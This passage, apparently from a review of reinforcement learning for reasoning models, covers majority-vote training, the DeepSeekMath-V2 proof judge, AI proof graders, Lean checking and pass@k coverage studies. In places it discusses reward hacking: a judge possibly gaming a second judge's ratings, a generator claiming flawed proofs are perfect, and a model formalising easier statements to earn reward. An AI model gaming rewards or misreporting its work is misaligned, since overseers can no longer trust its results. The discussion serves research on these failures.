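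This is good evidence that examples of explicit reasoning prepare a model to learn from weak labels. It doesn't isolate the effect of steps that support the answer, because the model also learned longer solutions and new methods from the traces. The repair also brought in outside information, because the researchers kept only traces with correct final answers. The model had therefore learned from tens of thousands of checked solutions before it began to train on its own votes.

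### Predicting success and catching collapse early

In these experiments, what the model knows before reinforcement learning starts is the best predictor of how well training works. Problem difficulty matters for the same reason. With TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 16.8 on the hardest. Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse within their training budget by training on only the easiest third of DAPO, and accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with true answers. They could also select these problems without labels, by choosing the ones on which the model's answers agreed most.

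Agreement is less reliable when many solutions share a misconception. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to such correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. Several methods add checks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased versions of a question. In experiments, this kept voting accuracy stable where ordinary majority voting made it fall sharply. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires a strong consensus before rewarding an answer and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to correct popular wrong answers. There is still no settled theory of when votes can be trusted, which *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November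 2026) describes as an obstacle to designing better methods.

Agreement that rises without a matching rise in accuracy is an early warning sign. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with majority votes and, separately, with true answers. With votes, the share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose much faster and then reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The vote-trained model ended at 22.1% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for training with true answers, although with only 30 problems, some of the second figure may come from memorised answers. In Wilson and colleagues' short run with votes, the gap between the vote reward and true accuracy also grew, from 9 to 15 points, while it stayed at 9 to 10 points in the run with true answers.

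Agreement also rises when a model is learning well, so rising agreement alone isn't a reason to stop training. A sudden jump is more worrying. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the reward and the model's distance from its starting distribution both jumped just as accuracy began to fall. Trainers can measure both without an answer key, and can also check whether unrelated problems have started to receive the same final answer. The most dependable check needs a small number of true answers. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test Shafayat and colleagues used, and holding back 1% of DAPO, about 170 labelled problems, was enough to find that step.

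## An AI judge for whole proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

Answer keys and majority votes compare final answers, but a proof problem gives the conclusion in advance. If the mask problem asked for a proof that Tyrion uses 12 masks, a solution built on "2 days in a day" would end with the same sentence as a sound one. A program that read only the last line would give both a reward of 1, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same reward.

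*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often call a proof valid despite obvious logical flaws. The DeepSeek team therefore trained a judge for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, then used its scores to train a proof generator. The judge works without a reference solution, since an open problem doesn't have one.

### Checking the judge's complaints

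The team collected 17,503 proof problems from a competition mathematics website. A DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The paper doesn't say how many of these human labels the process started with.

The judge writes a summary of the faults it finds and then gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the judge's is s′, the judge earns

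R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its response follows the required format. A judge that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

A judge can earn this reward in full by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the faults it lists aren't there. To prevent this, experts also scored the judge's written analyses, and the team trained a second judge on those scores. The second judge reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, multiplies the original reward, so a correct score backed by invented faults earns little.

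On held-out proofs, the average rating of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting expert scores stayed the same. The second judge gave those ratings, and the first was rewarded in training for raising them, so reward hacking could explain part of the improvement. The paper doesn't report how often the first judge's scores match the experts'.

### Paying the generator to admit mistakes

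When the team asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate judge easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made self-assessment part of the training. Each response contains a proof and an analysis in the judge's format, and earns

R = 0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_assessment.

R_proof is the judge's score for the proof. R_assessment is the product of two terms. The first is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score for its own proof and the judge's score, and the second is the second judge's rating of the written analysis. The table assumes that the second judge's rating is always 1.

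| Judge's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the judge detects a fault in a proof, the generator earns the most by repairing it, and earns more by admitting it than by hiding it. If the judge misses a fatal error, the proof scores 1, and the generator earns 0.76 if it admits the error but 1 if it claims the proof is perfect. If the judge catches such errors with probability d, admitting them changes the expected reward by 0.24 · (2d − 1). Admitting an error therefore raises the expected reward when d is above one half and lowers it when d is below one half.

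### Labels that keep pace with the generator

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts take longer to find them. The team first sped up the experts' work by showing them several of the judge's analyses for each proof. It then automated the labelling:

1. The judge analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the second judge makes m separate checks, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
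3. If at least k of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no agreement rate.

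Some invented figures show why repetition helps. Suppose the judge finds a real fault in only 10% of its readings, and reports an imaginary one in 5% of its readings of a sound proof. A single reading is then almost useless. Across 64 independent readings, the judge would find the real fault at least once 99.9% of the time, but it would also report a fault in 96% of sound proofs, so a second judge is needed to check its reports. Suppose each of those checks is right 80% of the time, and the team accepts an analysis as valid by a majority of five checks and requires two valid analyses to mark a proof down. The procedure then marks down about 99% of the flawed proofs. It gives 83% of the sound proofs their correct label of 1, sets 15% aside, and wrongly marks down 1.5%.

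The next judge trains on these labels and can learn to detect in one reading what previously took 64 readings. The extra computation is meant to keep the generation–verification gap open. By contrast, models in Song and colleagues' experiments judged each answer once, and the gap closed within a few rounds.

More readings only help with faults that the judge sometimes detects. If it detects a fault in 1% of readings, 64 readings will catch it 47% of the time. Suppose the generator's proof uses the rule that a sequence must converge if the differences between neighbouring terms shrink to zero. This rule is false, since the sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grow without limit. If the judge always accepts this rule, every analysis approves the step. The second judge reviews only the faults that an analysis reports, so it never examines the step, and the proof enters the next training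 set with a label of 1.

DeepSeek's design makes shared mistakes like this more likely. One model learns both judging roles, the generator starts from that model's parameters, and the next judge starts from a model trained to both write and judge proofs. Experts could expose such a mistake by occasionally reviewing proofs that passed every reading, but not by reviewing only the proofs on which the judges disagree.

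### Competition results

For each of the hardest problems, the generator wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs to address their reported faults, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the best proof of each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
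|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Both olympiad scores were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. The proofs of the 20 fully solved problems had each passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the generator usually identified the real faults in its own work. These results are the paper's best evidence for the judge, because human experts made the final decision. But they cover only 24 problems and can't show whether the starting model would have found the same proofs with enough attempts.

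A comparison on 91 easier problems is less convincing. DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but DeepSeek's own judge did the grading, and only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with that judge.

### AI graders against experts

Other groups have published comparisons between AI graders and experts, which the DeepSeek paper lacks. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had experts mark 435 AI solutions to 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. Its grader, ProofGrader, differed from the experts by 0.926 points on average. When it chose the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for choices based on the experts' own marks. An error of nearly a point does little harm when picking a promising proof, but it can hide the difference between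 a complete proof and one with a gap. ProofGrader also used reference solutions and marking schemes, so its accuracy doesn't carry over to open problems.

Google's ProofAutoGrader looks better still, partly because its developers measured agreement on average grades. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), it graded 840 solutions by 14 models, and the models' average grades correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. Averaging over 30 problems hides many errors on individual proofs. Correlation also ignores uniform leniency, so a grader that gave every model an average one point above the experts' would still have a correlation of 1. The paper recommends keeping human graders involved where individual grades have to be right. That recommendation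 matters for training, where each reward is the grade of a single proof.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared AI judges with experts on university-level proofs and found that the AI judges inflated grades. Little of this inflation came from judges favouring models from their own family, so a lab can't assume that a judge from another company will correct its own judge's leniency.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only when every verdict was favourable made acceptances more trustworthy, while a majority vote let more of the correct proofs through. DeepSeek's search used the stricter rule, which suits a final proof but can't catch a fault that every reading misses.

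AI assistance may bias human graders. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), who marked proofs as correct or incorrect, began to receive summaries written by o4-mini partway through the project. The paper found no significant change in how often they agreed with o4-mini's verdicts. DeepSeek's assisted labelling carries a similar risk, because a list of suspected faults can draw an expert's attention away from a fault that isn't listed.

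Few people can grade research-level proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten specialised research problems, some of which had been open for years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review.

### What Lean certifies

A proof checker removes the need for a judge's opinion. In Lean, a person or model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. The verdict doesn't depend on anything the generator has learned, so the checker would reject a proof that relied on a false claim about convergent sequences, even if many models made the same mistake.

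This makes Lean a good training signal. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, and AlphaProof, using heavy computation, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues note that a later formal system, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in prose. But a checker only accepts or rejects what the model writes, so the coverage limit still applies.

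By 2026, AI systems were producing Lean-checked proofs of major open problems. An internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that in rare cases the fluid speed they give becomes infinite at some points. According to Scientific American, OpenAI had the proof certified in Lean. The noze company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes 249 pages that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026, with results on ten problems open for at least a decade and a Lean proof of each.

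Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. If someone formalising the Navier–Stokes problem forgot to require a smooth initial flow, Lean would accept a proof about a fluid whose flow was not smooth at the start. A model that translates its own training problems into Lean can hack its reward in the same way, because an easier statement earns the same reward. Lean also can't determine who deserves credit for a proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one, which OpenAI denied.

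A certificate doesn't show how the model was trained either. It would be the same whether the model had learned from Lean's verdicts, an AI judge's scores or human proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof shows what an AI system can now do, but OpenAI's model is internal, so the proof can't be used as evidence for one source of training labels over another.

### Judging research proposals

In AI safety research, people often have to choose between proposals long before anyone knows which would have worked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make these choices as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, four per question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

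Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements the researchers called strongly confident. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human accuracy of 77%. DeepSeek's method starts from expert scores that a judge can learn to predict, but most of the raw expert preferences here would have been close to noise.

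The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and the worst matched on about 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and narrowly. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but it didn't consistently help the other models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, despite being at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

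Part of the problem is a systematic error, which repeated judging would not have fixed. The researchers and the models were both instructed to disregard how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave this too much weight. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the remaining 18. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

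In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected to the comparison with people because the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. The author who replied agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the labels may not reflect their considered opinions.

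Models do much better in the same field when their results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, and scored the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar result for AI research more broadly. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough to match the best human expert's score with less than half the computing. In both studies, the models could run an experiment, see the score and try again. A model comparing two proposals in TASTE gets no such feedback, and neither did the researchers who supplied the labels.

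## Does training get past the base model? The pass@k experiments

Reinforcement learning greatly raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, as section four described. That doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because a model that used to solve a problem once in 50 attempts and now solves it every time may have gained no coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025, revised November 2025) tested whether training adds coverage by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at the same problems.

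### The base models catch up

For mathematics, the researchers used the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B). They compared these with versions that other groups had already trained with RLVR, mostly using GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarding only correct answers. The tests ranged from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers usually sampled 128 to 1,024 solutions per problem.

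With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of technical questions that need calculation, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts (k = 128). Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also fell behind. Programming problems and mathematics problems with images showed the same pattern, although the starting models there already had some fine-tuning. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports the same result for GRPO, with the base model matching or passing the trained one as k rises to 256.

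Lists of the solved problems show that training added few new ones. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

### Lucky guesses and familiar solutions

With a thousand attempts at a problem, a model will reach some right answers by luck. So Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every solution that reached the right answer. The base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. The trained model also had 25, and 23 had at least one sound solution. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally guess without any working, which left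 18. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. Five of the seven had at least one sound solution, and one was ambiguous. The trained model solved six in fewer than 5% of attempts, and four had at least one sound solution.

Few of the successes in this sample were therefore due to luck, and the base model benefited from it no more than the trained one did. But the AIME check covers only 13 cases. In Mang and colleagues' experiment, a small trained model's coverage of AIME 2024 fell by more than half when an AI judge also had to approve the reasoning, so the height of these curves is uncertain. The programming results are more reliable, because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by chance.

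The researchers also asked whether the trained model's solutions look unusual to the base model. They measured this with perplexity:

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

T is the number of tokens in solution y, and P is the base model's probability for each token given the problem x and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means the base model gives every token a probability of 1. For two AIME problems, the trained model's 16 solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could readily have written the trained model's solutions.

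This test is weaker than the coverage comparison because it uses only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a single very unlikely choice. If a base model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, but the solution becomes 900,000 times less likely.

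### Six algorithms and a teacher

To check whether the choice of algorithm matters, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning methods on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on 500 problems from MATH. The last two rows of the table show results from continuing the GRPO run.

| Training | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 256 attempts |
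|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

These figures show a smaller effect than the headline result. All six methods more than doubled single-try accuracy and left coverage roughly unchanged, and on MATH all six finished slightly ahead of the base model. Coverage fell with further training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's score rose 3.2 points with one attempt but fell 4.4 points with 256 attempts.

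On Omni-MATH, the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above every trained model's single-try accuracy, so even if the base model's coverage were a ceiling, none of the methods came close to it. Sampling 32 solutions per problem during training instead of eight slightly improved the trained model's coverage, as did raising its sampling temperature, but the base model still had higher coverage at large k.

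Distillation, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. The distilled model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by the much stronger R1. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model in two ways on one dataset. Imitating worked solutions preserved or raised coverage on all six tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher than imitation with one attempt (40.8% vs. 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% vs. 66.9%).

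### What a finite number of attempts can prove

One sound solution proves that a model can solve a problem, but failures only put an upper bound on its success rate, as section two explained. After 256 failures in a row, the 95% bound is 1.2%, so a model may still solve a problem once in a hundred attempts even if it counts as unsolved at k = 256. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would succeed at an astronomically large k, but they argue that base models succeed at practical values of k.

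Chance also moves problems in and out of the solved set. Suppose the success rate on a problem is 0.3% both before and after training. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each have a 54% chance of solving it at least once. There is a 25% chance that only the trained model solves it, which looks like new coverage, and a 25% chance that only the base model does, which looks like a loss. A count of newly solved problems therefore means little without a count of those lost.

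The result also depends on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, a common setting. At each step, it keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, and drops the rest. A solution that needs a dropped token has a probability of exactly zero, so pass@k measures a model together with its sampling settings.

For someone who wants answers, the size of the improvement can matter more than whether the base model's success was rare or impossible. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, the base model could already solve the problem in principle, but nobody would have obtained the answer from it.

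### Longer training on more kinds of problem

One reply is that most training runs are too short and too narrow. In 2025 Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues describe the argument as follows: base models keep up with trained models only in fields where their earlier training was strong, and long training can expand what a model solves in other fields.

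A later report, NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes a full training method. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They sampled at a high temperature to keep the solutions varied, and skipped problems on which every attempt had the same result. They also penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Over time this penalty can hold back useful changes, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and restarted the optimiser. One such reset restored progress after programming scores dropped sharply.

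Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the required answer tags. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't measure coverage.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, measured it on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts on the puzzles. The first ProRL model kept an advantage up to the largest number of attempts shown on three kinds of puzzle: inferring a rule that transforms rows of numbers, planning the movement of boxes, and colouring a 20-point graph so that no two connected points match. In other cases it was only more reliable. On a different set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL scored 96% with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached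 100% with 2,048 attempts.

Prolonged training can help a model solve new problems, but the ProRL models lost more than three problems overall for each one they gained. The first ProRL model solved 36 questions that its starting model missed, and missed 163 that the starting model solved. For the second version, the counts were 48 and 175. Sampling noise alone would have produced about as many gains as losses. On puzzles that ask for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

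The probabilities of other models' solutions changed in the same directions. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions by R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under the model before and after ProRL (lower perplexity means higher probability). On olympiad problems that only the trained model solved, perplexity fell, for example from 1.65 to 1.38 for the Claude solutions. It rose on problems that the model solved before training but not after.

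### A few solutions from a teacher

As section two explained, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing directly from a problem when all its attempts fail. Cai and colleagues address this by adding solutions from a teacher model. In each round of training, they sample up to 256 solutions per problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. The teacher writes worked solutions to a few of these, and the model imitates them before practising with ordinary GRPO. The researchers ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

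Averaged over the models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models left 538 test problems unsolved, and 226 of these became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, about 38 that the starting models had solved were no longer solved. The difference between 226 problems gained and about 38 lost is hard to attribute to chance.

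Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the extra coverage, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. The teacher supplied only 20 to 43 solutions per round, and at most 103 for any one model, but these could still matter a great deal if the student applied their methods to other problems. The experiment did not test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, or the selected problems without the teacher, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

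Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with 256 attempts per problem. In the token-replacement experiments below, the base version of that model solved 68.3% of 120 AIME problems with the same number of attempts. If a prompt or length limit handicapped the starting models, some of the gains could have little to do with mathematics. Ordinary training also did better than the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests.

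### How training loses rare solutions

The loss of coverage resembles what happened to Song and colleagues' models when they trained repeatedly on their own verdicts. But the rewards in these experiments come from an answer key, so wrong labels can't be the main cause.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame updates on problems that the model can already solve. If p is the success rate on a problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises it at the rate

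k · (1 − p)^(k−1).

Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 40%, but raising it from 50% to 100% has almost no effect. If a problem has even one success in eight attempts, its pass@256 is probably close to the maximum already, yet most updates in ordinary training go to such problems. Those updates make the model's most common solutions even more common, and because all problems share the same parameters, they can also make rare solutions to other problems less likely.

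The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average single-try accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during this ordinary training, without a teacher. But the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before, which hid the gains in the total.

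Their better evidence comes from updating the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these attempts, because GRPO compares their rewards with one another and the rewards are all equal. These runs instead gave each wrong solution a reward of −1, which made the wrong solutions less likely. Suppose a model follows one wrong approach in 98% of its attempts and finds the right solution in 0.1%. If training halves the wrong approach's share and the other solutions grow in proportion, the right one rises to about 2.6%. The model can then find it in a few dozen attempts, although the training data contained no correct example.

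The method that Yuan and colleagues built on this idea mostly preserved coverage and in one case expanded it. On two of the harder tests, its pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's. On AIME 2025 it reached 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO, but the test has only 30 problems, so the lead over the base model is three problems. Its single-try accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's on all four tests. Stopping after five passes also recovered much of the lost coverage on one of the harder tests.

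*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) locates the damage in problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. GRPO then does nothing to preserve the rare solution, while updates from easier problems continue to narrow what the model writes, so the solution can vanish before it has appeared often enough for training to reinforce it. In Zhou's simplified account of training, the model ends up either always solving a problem or never solving it. At a 2% success rate, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, but that chance drops to zero if training ends with the model never solving it.

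Zhou's remedy, per-problem base anchoring, starts with eight solutions from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets the usual GRPO update. If none is, training replaces the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities on that problem:

loss = m · L_GRPO + (1 − m) · β · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

Here m is 1 if the base model succeeded and 0 if it didn't, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The anchor is meant to keep the model from losing rare solutions during training, but it can't add solutions that the base model lacks.

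In Zhou's results on Omni-MATH, anchoring raised pass@256 to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. It also raised single-try accuracy from 25.1% to 29.0%. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, training with anchoring lost 91 rarely solved problems, down from 654. These numbers need independent confirmation. Zhou describes every value as a direct measurement, but the pass@1 and pass@256 figures for the base model and the first GRPO run match Yue and colleagues' to the last decimal on both tests, even though the stated training lengths and batch sizes differ. A separate training run would be very unlikely to reproduce all of them.

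The two remedies also treat the hardest problems in opposite ways. Yuan and colleagues concentrate their updates on problems with no observed success, while Zhou withholds reward updates from those problems. Both could protect coverage, since Yuan and colleagues' method reduces the narrowing that comes from easy problems and Zhou's limits the effect of that narrowing on hard ones. Training a separate copy of the same model with each method, on the same data, would show which matters more.

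### A few choices that change the solution

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) intervened as a model generated text to find which changes in its output produce the higher accuracy, since comparing the final models can't show this. The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of it trained with GRPO, and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training had raised single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

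If training only sharpened the base model, sharpening without training should produce a similar gain. The researchers tried power sampling, which aims to draw a solution y with a probability proportional to

p(y | x)^4,

where p is the base model's own probability. A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The sampler approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a solution and deciding whether to keep the changes. On 500 MATH problems it recovered about 18% of the gain from training, but on the AIME problems it had no consistent advantage over ordinary or greedy decoding.

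Using a few of the trained model's tokens worked much better. At each position, the researchers compared the two models' most probable next tokens. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and sampled from the base model as usual everywhere else. The trained model's tokens made up about 4% of the text, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, 90.5% of the gain. Each of these tokens also changes what the base model generates next. Solutions grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the trained model's average.

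| What the base model wrote with | Single-try accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 10.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The trained model starts its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with the same word recovered 35% of the gain. The later choices contributed more. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than visible second thoughts. Inserting "Wait" by rule lowered accuracy, probably because the rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well.

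These results count against the view that training only makes the base model's most probable solutions more probable, but they don't rule out the broader view that it selects among solutions the base model can already produce. RLVR uses an answer key, so it can favour a correct solution that is less probable than a wrong one under the base model, which power sampling can't do. The models also count as disagreeing whenever their first choices differ, even if the trained model's choice was already common in the base model. This happens, for example, if the base model gives one token 40% and another 30%, and the trained model reverses the order. The sampler also had trouble with long solutions. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so a better sampler might recover more.

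Zhang and colleagues' coverage results further complicate Yue and colleagues' interpretation. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. Randomly picking one of the two models to write each whole solution, in proportions that matched the combination's single-try accuracy, solved only 61.5%. The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own coverage suggests, perhaps because the combination keeps more of the base model's variety. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but the 95% interval for its lead over the base model runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The combination also runs both models at every token. The researchers say the result doesn't establish that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

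*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors and found that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the output probabilities, while leaving those representations largely unchanged. This supports the narrower reading, but the result concerns only arithmetic errors, so it doesn't settle whether training can teach a new way to combine steps.

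### Combining known skills

Mathematics tests are poor evidence of new skills because nobody knows exactly what was in a base model's pretraining data. Invented tasks give researchers more control. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model learns functions that transform strings of letters and must then apply several in a row. For example, moving the last letter of "cat" to the front gives "tca", and shifting each letter one place along the alphabet then gives "udb". A combination counts as new only if it appeared in neither the fine-tuning nor the reinforcement learning, even if the model practised each function separately. The functions come from a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (not the Yuan of the overtraining study), who argued that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

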